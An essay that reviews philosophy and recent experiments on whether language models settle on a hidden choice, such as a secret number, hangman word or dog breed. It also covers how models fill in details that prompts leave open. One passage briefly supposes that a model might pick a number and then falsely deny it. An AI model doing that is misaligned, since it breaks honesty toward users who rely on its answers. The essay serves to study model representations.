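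Hume reported that philosophers had rejected a similar option because representing every possible size at once seemed to need an infinite mind. An example in Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* makes this less worrying. A room may or may not contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, which gives 32 possible rooms and 80 questions of the form "How likely is a chair, given a window?" Icard describes a small network with one unit for each item and one number for each of the ten pairs of items. It generates one room after another by switching units on and off at random, with odds that depend on those numbers. With his numbers, 81% of the generated rooms with a window and a lamp also have a chair, compared with 24% of those with a stove and a sink. The generated rooms provide answers to all 80 questions, although the network doesn't contain a list of rooms.

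Researchers have also used weighted sets to interpret language. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that generates tabletop scenes by randomly choosing how many objects there are, whether each is a mug, a can or a bowl, and what colour it is. A language model translates a sentence such as "there's at least two green cans" into a condition on the program, which then generates only scenes that meet it. Every object in a generated scene has a definite shape and colour, including objects the sentence didn't mention. To answer a question about green mugs, the system calculates how likely each possible answer is across these scenes. The system is evidence that a weighted set can represent a description that leaves details open, but not that language models contain such a set, because the language model here only translates and the separate program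 supplies the weighted set.

A default instance is a typical dog that stands in for the kind until something overrides it. The best-known version of this idea is in Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), which proposed that people understand situations using frames, remembered structures with slots for details. Minsky conjectured that every slot in a stored frame holds a weakly attached default. Someone who hears "John kicked the ball" therefore imagines "a vaguely particular ball", probably with a default size, colour and weight. This now looks too strong as a claim about imagination, given the non-commitment that Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman found, but it could still be true of language models.

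When the user adds "Make it a poodle", the poodle replaces a default labrador without conflict, because the labrador was only a stand-in, whereas a fixed labrador is a choice that the new instruction overturns. The default description is false if the state favours no breed, or if it favours one that context can't override. This description is close to Hume's view that a particular idea serves for the whole kind because the mind is ready to bring up others.

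There is some evidence that models can reason with defaults. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference about kinds. One pattern has the premises that dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. The accepted conclusion is that Fido is hairy, since an exception to one default shouldn't affect the others. Several of the strongest models did well on many of the patterns. However, most models either failed to separate default conclusions from strict deductions or read sentences like "Dogs are hairy" as "All dogs are hairy". Some of the models were as old as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so current models may not fail in the same ways. The prompts also supplied the rules about dogs, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model that reads only "a dog" assumes that the dog has hair and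 four legs.

Finally, the state may have no content about dogs. It would just be a set of numbers that makes some tokens more likely than others, like an entry in an enormous table that lists the odds of the next token after every possible text. Berkeley came close to this view when he compared ordinary names to letters in algebra, although he thought each letter still marked a quantity. This description is false if anything in the state represents a dog, and whether anything does depends on what it takes for a model to represent something.

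### The same odds from all five

Suppose an experimenter copies the conversation and begins the reply in the copy with "The dog is a". Suppose also that each breed name is a single token and that the model gives "labrador" a probability of 0.5, "beagle" 0.3 and "poodle" 0.2. These probabilities need not be the weights of a weighted set, though they look like them.

Let s(b) be the weight that the earlier state gives to breed b, and let n(w | b) be the probability that the model writes the word w when the breed is b. Then

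$$P(w) = \sum_b s(b)\, n(w \mid b)$$

In the weighted-set description, s is 0.5 for labrador, 0.3 for beagle and 0.2 for poodle, and the model always writes the name of the breed it draws. In the fixed-instance description, s is 1 for labrador and 0 for the others, and the model writes "labrador" with probability 0.5, "beagle" with probability 0.3 and "poodle" with probability 0.2. Both descriptions give the same sum, as do many other splits between s and n, and the model could produce the same probabilities with no s at all.

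| Description | What the state carries about breed | How 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 arise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instance | Labrador | The model follows the instance loosely and writes another breed half the time |
| General content | No breed, or an open place for one | Learned associations between dogs and breed names come into play when a name is due |
| Weighted set | Labrador 0.5, beagle 0.3, poodle 0.2 | The model passes the weights on to the words |
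| Default instance | Labrador, weakly attached | The model keeps the default half the time and otherwise replaces it with beagle or poodle, in the ratio three to two |
| No content about dogs | Nothing | Arithmetic leads from the tokens to the scores without representing a dog on the way |

The fixed instance needs the most extra assumptions here, because it would be odd for a model that already represents a labrador to write "labrador" only half the time. But training might reward variety in stories, and the sampling settings also affect how closely the words follow the state. Changing the temperature changes the odds of each word but not the state, so those odds can't simply be the weights the state gives to each breed.

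If a hundred people each wrote a story about a dog and fifty wrote about labradors, those fifty may have had a labrador in mind from the start. A hundred runs of a model on the same prompt can't differ in this way unless hidden reasoning has already made their texts different.

Different states can give the same odds for what comes next, as an example with digits shows. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then repeats. Ann starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0 followed by 1. She knows the random digit comes next, so she gives 0 and 1 even odds. Ben sees 1 followed by 0. Either his 0 was the random digit and another 0 comes next, or his 1 was the random digit and a 1 comes next. He also gives even odds. If the next digit is 0 for both of them, Ann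 becomes certain that another 0 will follow, and Ben becomes certain that a 1 will. Their predictions now differ because they had already learned different things about the source when their odds were the same.

Shai and colleagues found that small transformers keep such differences. They trained one on a source for which an ideal observer can be in any of 36 states of belief, many of which give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the ideal observer's beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's activations, while distances between the next-token odds accounted for only 31%. The network was tiny and its data artificial, but the result shows that a transformer's state can contain information that its next-token odds don't reflect.

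### Are the odds about breeds or only about words?

General content and a weighted set are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both leave the breed unsettled, and defenders of each can agree that the model computes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They disagree about whether those numbers are part of what the state represents or only describe how the model gets from representing a dog to producing a word.

In *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate*, a paper on human vision, Nave (2021) distinguishes having a single interpretation from having full detail. This distinction helps separate general content, which is one interpretation of the dog with a detail missing, from a weighted set, which is several interpretations, each with that detail filled in.

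The argument for general content starts from the fact that a tendency to give a particular example doesn't show that the example was already in mind. Someone asked to name a vegetable is more likely to say "carrot" than "kohlrabi", but it doesn't follow that she was thinking of carrots when she read "Eat your vegetables". Icard accepts this point, even though he thinks that people's probabilities often do consist in tendencies to generate examples. On his view, anyone who can come up with instances of a concept has some distribution over the instances they might produce, but it is a further, substantive claim that this distribution encodes the person's own uncertainty. For that claim to be true, the distribution has to capture how likely things look from the person's point of view, respond to evidence and help to guide action.

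*Is perception probabilistic?* (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case. Two of its four authors argue that human perception represents probabilities, and two argue that the evidence doesn't show it. The sceptics, including Block, imagine a single-celled organism with two sensors that approaches whenever their combined signal is strong enough. One sensor responds to a food and the other to a chemical that happens to correlate with the first sensor's reliability. A scientist could describe the organism as approaching food only when it is sure, and could write down a probability distribution that fits its behaviour, but nothing in the organism represents possible distances to food, let alone their probabilities. A critic could make the same objection to someone who reads probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 off a language model and attributes them to its idea of the dog.

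Fiction adds another difficulty. If the weights are degrees of confidence, there should be something to be right or wrong about. The postman who hears barking can be 50% confident that the dog is a labrador, but the dog in an unwritten story has no breed yet. At best, the model's odds are about how the text will continue. The philosopher Steven Gross discusses whether probabilities in perception belong to the content of a representation or to the attitude that goes with it. In this case, the model could either represent that there is a 50% chance of a labrador or be 50% confident of a labrador. The difficulty arises either way, because there is no real dog for the chance or the confidence to be about.

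The defender of the weighted set can reply that this requirement is too strict. In the same paper, Jehee and Denison, who argue that perception is probabilistic, count a distribution as represented when it can be worked out from neural activity and later stages of processing use it. They cite experiments in which researchers extracted a distribution over the angle of a pattern from activity in the visual cortex. When the distribution was wider, people's decisions changed as they should if people were accounting for the added uncertainty. By Jehee and Denison's standard, a state can represent weights without listing them, as Icard's furniture network does.

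The condition about use matters most. Jehee and Denison point out that processing can lose information but never create it, so on their minimal definition even cells in the retina represent the angle of a line. Similarly, if a model computes breed odds from its state, the information needed for them was already in that state and the model's weights. The state's content can still be general, depending on whether anything uses the odds as odds about breeds before a breed name is due.

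A better argument for the weighted set is that human authors often have a breed in mind before they mention it, and the breed affects what they write in the meantime. A good predictor of their text should therefore keep track of which breed the author may have in mind, just as Ann and Ben keep track of the source's position. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) takes the earlier work to show that a transformer that predicts as well as possible must represent probabilities for the entire future of the text. On that view, the model's state after "Write a story about a dog" already includes probabilities for labrador stories and poodle stories.

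This is a serious argument, but it supports the weighted set only with two further assumptions. The first is that probabilities over future texts are also probabilities over dogs. Many dog stories never mention a breed, and their writers may never have chosen one, in which case there is no hidden breed to track. The second is that a real language model comes close to ideal prediction in this respect, whereas the networks that Shai and colleagues studied learned from sources with a handful of hidden states.

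The two descriptions can be very close, as Nanay's exchange with the philosopher John Morrison shows. Suppose you see a scarlet dress at dusk. Morrison thinks you have different degrees of confidence in different colours, while Nanay thinks you see the dress as reddish, then as red, and as scarlet once the room is light. Morrison objects that some shades look more likely than others even at dusk, whereas seeing the dress only as reddish seems to leave them all equally likely. Nanay replies that if I tell you my armchair is red and ask you to visualise it, you will tend to represent some shades as more likely than others, because you have seen armchairs before.

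If the image itself represents some shades as more likely, as the reply allows, it is hard to see how it differs from a weighted set. A safer answer would be that the armchairs you have seen influence which shade you supply when you need one, but until then you represent only "red". Nanay also argues from simplicity, here and in *Bayes or determinables?* (2012), that we needn't add probability distributions because we already have reason to think that people perceive general properties. This argument is weaker for a language model, which produces a distribution at every step by design.

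Suppose the model opens a story with a dog swimming in a lake and later calls the dog a labrador. On the weighted-set description, the weight on labradors made the lake more likely. On the general-content description, the model wrote about a dog in a lake, and the lake then made "labrador" more likely. Both routes can produce the same stories equally often, so counting finished stories wouldn't show which description is better. The weighted set is better if the state contained separate breed weights before the lake appeared and they influenced the opening, while general content is better if the model worked out breed odds only when a breed was due. If breed weights are present but have only a slight influence, the choice between the descriptions may be partly a matter of wording.

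### Different answers for different properties

These descriptions conflict only when they concern the same property. A state could leave the dog's breed open and still include a default size, because whether a dog is big enough to knock someone over often matters to a story, while its breed seldom does. The state could also include a weighted set of possibilities for the dog's sex, since an English story will probably soon use "he" or "she".

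The properties also constrain each other. A default weight of 30 kilograms doesn't fit a beagle, so a state with that default leaves the breed open only among fairly large dogs, at least until the user mentions that the dog is small. The alternatives in a weighted set can also be general. A state might assign 0.7 to a family pet and 0.3 to a stray without specifying a breed for either.

Rahnev and Block suggest describing human perception as a single best guess with a measure of uncertainty. Someone might see "green apple", with one uncertainty value for the colour and another for the kind of object. For the dog, this would be "labrador" with an uncertainty value and nothing about beagles or poodles. That is more information than a default alone, but less than a weighted set of breeds. The guess can also be partly general, since "labrador" leaves open whether the dog is black, yellow or chocolate.

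## When a model says it has secretly chosen something, has it?

Of the five descriptions of a model's state, the fixed instance is the easiest to test. An experimenter can ask a model to choose something and keep it secret, then check whether its later answers all follow from one choice. If a model doesn't settle on a particular object even when asked to pick one, it probably doesn't settle on a particular breed when it merely reads "a dog".

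*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave an early statement of the problem using the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks a chat model to think of an object without naming it. A person would pick something, such as a hamster, and answer every question about it. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the model picks nothing at this stage and produces each answer when the question arrives, consistent with its earlier answers. Once it has answered that the object is alive and smaller than a cat, the game could still end with a hamster, a frog or a sparrow.

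Their evidence is that the model's answer can change when the user regenerates it. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the model replies "a hamster". The user regenerates that reply and gets "a frog", which fits the earlier answers equally well. They argue that this couldn't happen if the model had thought of one object at the start.

They describe this behaviour without reporting how often it occurs. The argument also depends on the model reporting its object truthfully, since a model that had represented a hamster all along might still occasionally write "frog". But if the revealed animals vary widely among hamsters, frogs and sparrows, a hamster chosen at the start doesn't explain them. Consistent replies would be weaker evidence that the model had made a choice. Even if every regenerated reply were "a hamster", the model might just favour "hamster" whenever the text calls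 for a small animal, without having chosen one at the start.

### Choices that differ between runs and choices that the text fixes

The twenty-questions argument applies to a choice that could have come out differently in another conversation with the same visible text, as a person's could. A model that keeps no hidden reasoning can't make such a choice, but it could still make one that is determined by the prompt and so would be the same every time.

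An experimenter can look for either kind by comparing reveals. Suppose that many users ask a model to think of a dog and keep the breed secret. The model replies "Done" each time, and when they later ask for the breed, it names a labrador 50% of the time, a beagle 30% and a poodle 20%. Two reveals drawn independently from these odds name the same breed with probability

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

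If a model that has made a choice always reports it truthfully, the possibilities are as follows.

| What the model had done when it replied "Done" | Two reveals in forks of one conversation | Reveals in two conversations with the same visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Made a run-specific choice | Always agree | Agree 38% of the time |
| Made a prompt-fixed choice | Always agree | Always agree |
| Made no choice | Agree 38% of the time | Agree 38% of the time |

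When a model strongly favours one answer, it is hard to tell whether the prompt has already fixed its choice or it has made no choice. If the model names a labrador 99% of the time, two reveals will match about 98% of the time, even if the model settles on the labrador only when somebody asks.

A choice fixed by the prompt can also look specific to one run if the wording varies between runs. "Think of a dog" and "Please think of a dog" might lead to different breeds. Similarly, if the model replies "Done" in one conversation and "Ready" in another, its internal states differ and could in principle represent different breeds. Shanahan and colleagues mention a deliberate version, in which the model writes its object in code in the visible conversation. An experimenter looking for a hidden choice therefore has to keep every visible word the same, including the model's.

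### Adding up the "yes" answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 with fixed wording of this kind. In every trial, the user asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the next message was a reply saying it had done so. The user then asked whether the number was, say, 4. The researchers ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers, with only one question per trial.

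Suppose a player picks a number before hearing the question and answers honestly. The chance that this player answers "yes" to 4 is then the chance that they picked 4, and the same goes for the other numbers. Since the player must have picked one of the ten, the chances add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{picked } i) = 1$$

This holds even if the player likes some numbers more than others.

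Eleven of the 17 models had sums of 0.045 or less. Seven of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never answered "yes" in their 2,000 trials. These models can't have both picked a number and answered honestly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models treat each question as a guess that is probably wrong, which makes "no" more likely whatever the number. A model that picked 7 and then denied it would also have a sum of 0, but there is little reason to suspect that in such a simple game.

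A few models came close to 1, including LLaMA 3.1 8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. An honest player with a secret number must have a sum of 1, but a player without one can also get that sum. For example, a player who hasn't picked a number could roll a ten-sided die for each question and answer "yes" only when it shows 1. This player would answer "yes" to each number 10% of the time, so the sum would be exactly 1.

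GPT-4o's score breaks down as follows.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers (%) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 20 | 60.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The text before the question was the same in every trial, so GPT-4o was in the same state each time. If that state had contained one number and the model had reported it accurately, one column would show about 100 and the others about 0. Instead, the figures look like those from a crowd of people in which about 60% picked 7 and 20% picked 6. The sum can therefore be close to 1 without coming from a secret number.

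The sum also changed when it shouldn't have. When Huang and colleagues changed the range to 1 to 3, GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18, meaning the model answered "yes" to nearly three in four questions on average. With a range of 1 to 20, the sum fell to 0.08. It also rose from 0.985 at a temperature of 0.1 to 1.245 at 0.7, although temperature affects only the sampling, not the model's state.

At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5%, and to almost nothing else. A low temperature turns a moderate preference into a nearly constant answer, so this result alone is not good evidence that the prompt had fixed a choice of 7. At a temperature of 1, 7 was already the only number for which "yes" was more likely than "no", so lowering the temperature was bound to exaggerate the pattern. People also choose 7 most often when asked for a random number, and the model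 may have learned that habit from human text.

### Contradictions in a long game

A player who is thinking of a cow can answer "Is it heavier than a bicycle?" by comparing a cow with a bicycle. A player with no object in mind must instead find an answer that fits all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. Huang and colleagues therefore expected models to contradict themselves eventually. They asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to think of an object, then asked them up to 250 questions comparing its volume, length, weight, density or hardness with that of familiar things. They counted a contradiction as soon as no object on their list could fit all the answers, for example when a model had said the object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

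GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction, and in the others it lasted longer than GPT-4o mini.

Another condition of the same experiment weakens this evidence that the models had no object in mind. When the researchers told GPT-4o at every step what its object was, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games, and in 72.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of properties such as weight and length. A missing object is therefore not needed to explain most of the contradictions, since a model that is told its object is a cow can still get wrong whether a cow is longer than a guitar. Huang and colleagues conclude that holding on to an object is the main difficulty, but the share of games without a contradiction rose from 13.5% to 27.5%, which suggests that it is one difficulty among several.

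### Drifting answers and deferred commitment

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a numbered list of ten items and told it to choose one in secret. A second model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers asked the first model, in a fork of the conversation, which item it had chosen. They set that model's temperature to 0, except for some reasoning versions that didn't allow it, so sampling noise can't explain most of the changes they found in its reported choice.

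When the items were numbers, GPT-4o changed the item it named after 43% of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed it after every turn. When the items were things such as animals, the rates were 23% for GPT-4o and 12% for Claude. Almost every game included at least one change. Yet GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other, according to the model that judged them. Shanahan and colleagues had described this pattern, in which the answers stay consistent with each other while the object changes.

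Luo and colleagues treat the item named in the fork as the model's internal belief at that point, and conclude that these beliefs drift. Their attempt to fix the problem gives some reason to doubt that the named item is such a belief. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, in several ways. One penalised it for moving away from the odds it had given the ten items at the first probe. Drift fell from 37% of turns to 14%, but every game still included contradictory yes-or-no answers. With ordinary training on its replies to the probe, only about one in seven games included contradictions, but drift fell only to 32%. If one stored item had produced both the replies to the probe and the yes-or-no answers, making that item steadier should have improved both. The percentages suggest that there were only about 21 games per version, so this is only a hint.

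Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. The probe question changes the state that produces the answer. If the model answers 3 at one point and 7 at another, it may have changed its choice, or it may never have made one.

To test this, Shkolnikov gave two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The experimental program supplied the "DONE" itself, so every run had the same text at this point. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers spread over the ten options and changed from one probe to the next, much as they had in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

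In the control condition, the hidden instructions also contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." About 99.9% of the answer probability then went to option 8, and the drift almost disappeared. When asked instead for the number listed beside the option, both models gave the correct number in all 160 cases.

The control shows that the probe works. The models understood the question and could keep a secret through several turns, so a general inability to play the game doesn't explain their scattered answers in the other condition. But in the control, the choice was written in the context, where the model could reread it at every step. A choice that existed only as a pattern of activations might be harder to report, and the experiment didn't test such a choice.

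The experiment was also narrow because every condition used the same list of options and the same secret option. The program also supplied the questions and answers in the main game, and by the end these ruled out every option except option 8, so a model could have worked out the secret option without reading it in its instructions. The early probes, when all ten options still fitted, are therefore more informative than the late ones. One independent researcher did the work, though the difference is large enough to make a chance result unlikely.

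In another version, Shkolnikov let the sampling procedure pick an option and then added that option to the conversation. The model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases, so a choice already in the text works as well as one made in advance. When asked why it had chosen an option, the model gave an explanation that matched whichever option it had just named, although it had made no earlier choice for a reason to influence. Ullman suspects that people do something similar when they describe the shoes of someone they had imagined without considering what the person was wearing.

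### What an impossibility theorem rules out

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that no standard chat model could play such games properly. In hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a row of blanks. The player guesses letters, and the host has to show where each guessed letter occurs in the word, if it does.

Their theorem is about agents whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Its conclusion is that no such agent can guarantee both of these properties:

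- Hidden-state consistency: there is some fixed secret for which every reply is correct.
- Public underdetermination: until the rules of the game single out one secret, the visible conversation fits at least one other.

With a concrete pair of words, the proof runs like this.

1. The player has guessed T, and the host has shown it at the end of a six-letter word. The conversation fits both "planet" and "basket".
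2. The player now guesses N. If the secret is "planet", the host must show an N in the fourth place. If it is "basket", the host must reply that there is no N.
3. The agent has the same visible conversation in both cases, so its odds of giving each reply are also the same.
4. The same odds can't make the first reply certain in one case and the second reply certain in the other.

All four steps are correct, but they don't prove the theorem as stated. They compare two games with identical conversations, one in which the secret is "planet" and one in which it is "basket". An agent that always chooses "planet" never plays a game in which the secret is "basket".

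A simpler game shows that such an agent can have both properties. Suppose the agent always picks 7 when someone asks it to think of a number from 1 to 10. It answers "yes" when asked whether the number is greater than 5, and "yes" when asked whether it is odd. The conversation now fits both 7 and 9. The agent then answers "no" when asked whether the number is 9, which leaves only 7. Every reply was correct for one fixed secret, even though the conversation didn't rule out 9 until the last answer. The agent needed no private memory, since it could have worked out every reply from the visible text and a fixed rule.

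The proof establishes that an agent without private memory can't be right about every secret that still fits the conversation. It therefore excludes a run-specific choice, which needs two games to have the same visible text and different secrets, but it doesn't exclude a prompt-fixed choice. Baldelli and colleagues come close to saying this in an appendix, where they note that a model that always takes the most probable token would have the same secret every time it received the same prompt. Such a model would meet the definitions.

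Prompt-fixed secrets matter in practice because models produce some words more often than others. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word at the end, GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" most often, GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python", and two Qwen3 models leaned towards "elephant" and "apple". The models may have settled on these words at the start, or they may tend to produce them when asked for an ordinary word that fits the pattern on the board.

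### Forked games, with and without private notes

Experiments in the same paper help decide between these possibilities. After four turns of hangman, Baldelli and colleagues forked the conversation. In one fork, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five candidates all fitted the letters shown so far and included the revealed word. A model passed if it answered "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the rest. A model that always played "planet" and answered honestly would pass, so failing the test can be evidence against a choice fixed by the prompt as well as one specific to that run.

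They ran 50 games for each model and method. They also used a second task, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. The pass rates, in percent, were as follows.

| What the model could use | Hangman, lowest to highest of four models | Illness, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2 to 12 | 2 to 26 |
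| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82 to 98 | 16 to 82 |
| Short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76 to 100 | 18 to 96 |

Without private memory, the models failed at least 88% of their hangman games, and the failures don't fit a model that had chosen one word and was answering honestly about it. GPT-OSS 20B mostly answered "no" to every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another fork. GPT-OSS 120B often answered "yes" to several candidates. The few passes are hard to interpret because a strong preference for one word could be enough to produce a pass. If the model was very likely to reveal "planet", it may also have been more likely to answer "yes" to "planet" than to the other candidates.

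With private notes, the model could look up its secret. In one game, GPT-OSS 120B's notes contained the word "planet", the letters guessed so far and the number of lives left. Existing memory tools, which save and retrieve material from the visible conversation, helped little or not at all in hangman, because the secret had never appeared there. Models that used these tools passed between 0% and 14% of the time.

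Some failures had other causes. Qwen3 32B passed the illness task at most 20% of the time, whatever memory it had, and without private memory it often revealed the secret illness during the conversation. A model that has a secret may still fail this kind of test by giving it away.

### Whether hidden reasoning survives to the next turn

If a model picks a beagle in its hidden reasoning, it has made a choice specific to that run. But it can keep to that choice in the next turn only if the service leaves the reasoning in the context.

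Baldelli and colleagues recorded a clear case of a model's choice not lasting from one turn to the next. In November 2025, they asked Gemini 3 to host a game of hangman. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", so it was telling the truth when it told the user that it had a word in mind. The user then asked whether there was an A. In the next summary the secret word was "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A.

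They tried the same game with ChatGPT and Claude, and later got replies from all three models that no word was stored anywhere. These replies are weak evidence. The user had more or less told the models what to reply by asking them to be completely honest and to admit it if they could not see the word in the conversation. The replies also came after the question, so Shkolnikov's objection applies to them as much as to any other report.

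Reasoning can also make a late choice look like an early one. Huang and colleagues asked models to perform a mathematical magic trick. The user tells the model to think of four numbers, repeat them in the same order, and then move, set aside and discard some of them over several turns. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left always matches the one set aside. Most models that answered directly got the two to match in fewer than 10% of attempts, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, succeeded in all 150. Because all the instructions were still in the context at the end, DeepSeek-R1 could have picked four numbers in its final reasoning and gone through the whole trick then, so its success doesn't show that it had picked them at the beginning.

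Baldelli and colleagues base their claim that chat services discard reasoning between turns on documentation from OpenAI and Hugging Face that they consulted in autumn 2025. Language models don't have to work this way. Their own experiment kept the reasoning, which took about ten times as much private text as the short notes. A company could decide to do the same without users noticing. The 2025 documentation therefore doesn't settle what services do in late 2026, and the answer may differ between a company's chat website and its interface for programmers.

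An experimenter using a commercial service can test whether hidden information survives from the earlier turn by comparing the model's reveals. If reveals always agree within a conversation but differ between conversations with the same visible text, something hidden has survived. If the model's weights are public, the experimenter can run it herself and decide exactly what goes into the context.

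### What is left when there is no fixed instance

If a model has not picked a breed, that rules out only one of the five descriptions, the fixed instance. The other four remain, so it does not follow that the model represents a dog in general.

The spread of answers over Shkolnikov's ten options could come from a weighted set, in which the state represents all ten and gives each a weight. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as existing in superposition, with each answer ruling some out, but they don't mean to imply that the model explicitly represents these objects. Huang and colleagues do suggest that models keep a diffuse distribution over the objects and prune it as the game proceeds, but they infer this from the answers alone. A model could also give consistent answers by consulting the earlier questions and answers in its context, without representing any list of candidates.

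GPT-4o's bias toward 7 is equally consistent with a default instance. If 7 stands in for the number until something overrides it, the model will mostly answer "yes" to 7 and "no" to the rest, and it will name another number once its answers have ruled out 7. A state with no content about numbers could produce the same replies through learned associations between words. So could a state with general content, which here would represent a number from 1 to 10 without specifying which.

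The experiments count against the model having made a choice that it later reports faithfully. They can't rule out a weaker version, in which the model's state already leans towards one breed or number but only loosely influences what it later writes. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether such early decisions exist.

The results of these games also may not apply to the dog in the hall. In all these experiments, the user asked for a choice and then gave the model nothing to do with it except answer questions. If a model is about to write three pages about a dog, settling the breed early could help it keep the story consistent. So a model might fail to pick a secret number when asked, but still settle on a labrador before the first sentence of a story, even though nobody asked it to choose a breed.

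## What do models do when a request leaves a detail open?

People often ask a model for a story, a picture or a program and omit details they haven't thought about or don't care about. Suppose a user types "Write a few lines about a dog". The model can leave the breed out ("The dog slept by the stove"), fill it in ("The old beagle slept by the stove"), or ask ("What breed is the dog?"). It can also combine these, such as by describing a beagle and then offering to change the breed.

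### Stories can leave out what pictures have to show

A three-page story about a dog can leave out its breed and colour. If the user asks for a realistic colour picture, every visible part of the dog needs a colour, and the ears need a shape. The picture can still leave open details such as the dog's ancestry, its exact weight and the colour of its far side.

A picture of a brown dog is weak evidence that the model represented a brown dog when it read the request, because the picture had to show some colour, just as Anscombe's book had to land on some exact spot on the table. Many image generators also start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the prompt. With different noise, the same prompt can produce a white dog, so the noise may have determined a colour that the model's representation of the prompt left open.

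*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared what image generators draw by default with what they can draw on request. It used 930 prompts that mention no visual details of the main object, such as "The dog plays in the grass", and 14,641 more specific versions, such as "The brown dog plays in the grass". A second model estimated how well each picture matched descriptions such as "a brown dog". One generator drew refrigerators in few colours when the prompt mentioned no colour, but it could draw other colours on request. Similarly, a generator that keeps drawing the same kind of dog may be able to draw many others. Larger generators were generally better at drawing requested details, but their pictures varied less when the prompt left details open. *GRADE* (2024) had earlier found at least one default of this kind for almost every concept it covered.

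A story that never mentions a dog's breed is consistent with the model representing no particular breed, but also with several other descriptions of the model's state. A novelist who pictures a labrador may never mention the breed because it doesn't matter to the plot. A model learns from human stories, and if these seldom name a breed, the model will seldom name one either, whatever its state contains. The omission is better evidence that the model represents no particular breed when the story's other details don't point to one. A dog with short yellow fur that weighs 30 kilograms and loves swimming suggests a labrador, even if the story never uses the word.

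### Requirements that the prompt omits

Developers who build products on language models write much longer prompts, but these also leave details open. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten. They then checked how often replies from three models met each requirement.

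In one study, each case was a combination of a requirement, a model and a prompt. In 41.1% of the cases where the prompt omitted the requirement, at least 98% of the replies met it anyway. This happened more often for format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, than for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

Yang and colleagues describe the models as guessing these requirements, but a reply can meet a requirement that the model never considered. For example, one requirement was to avoid special characters, which any reply without them meets. The 41.1% therefore includes some details that the models left out as well as details they filled in.

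The guesses were also unstable. How often replies met an omitted requirement depended on which other requirements the prompt stated, and this rate varied more than twice as much between prompts as the rate for stated requirements. Model updates also changed this rate. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. A model that always gives the dog a breed under one prompt may therefore stop when the user adds an unrelated instruction.

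### Ten programs from one description

A program, like a picture, has to be specific, because it must do something with every input, even if it only reports an error. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The request doesn't say whether decimals count. Every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returned the largest number of any kind, but the person who wrote the task wanted the largest whole number.

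Richter and Papadakis measured how common this is using 378 beginner-level programming tasks that other researchers had rewritten in three ways, making them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They asked each of three models for ten programs per task and ran all the programs on the same test inputs. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of rewriting.

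With 25 programs per task, the range fell to between 23.8% and 61.6%. The largest drop was on the ambiguous tasks for the model Qwen3 32B, from 73.0% to 23.8%. Such drops are easy to explain if the models sometimes write a rarer version. Suppose a model writes a different version of the program 5% of the time. The chance that the usual version appears every time is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$$

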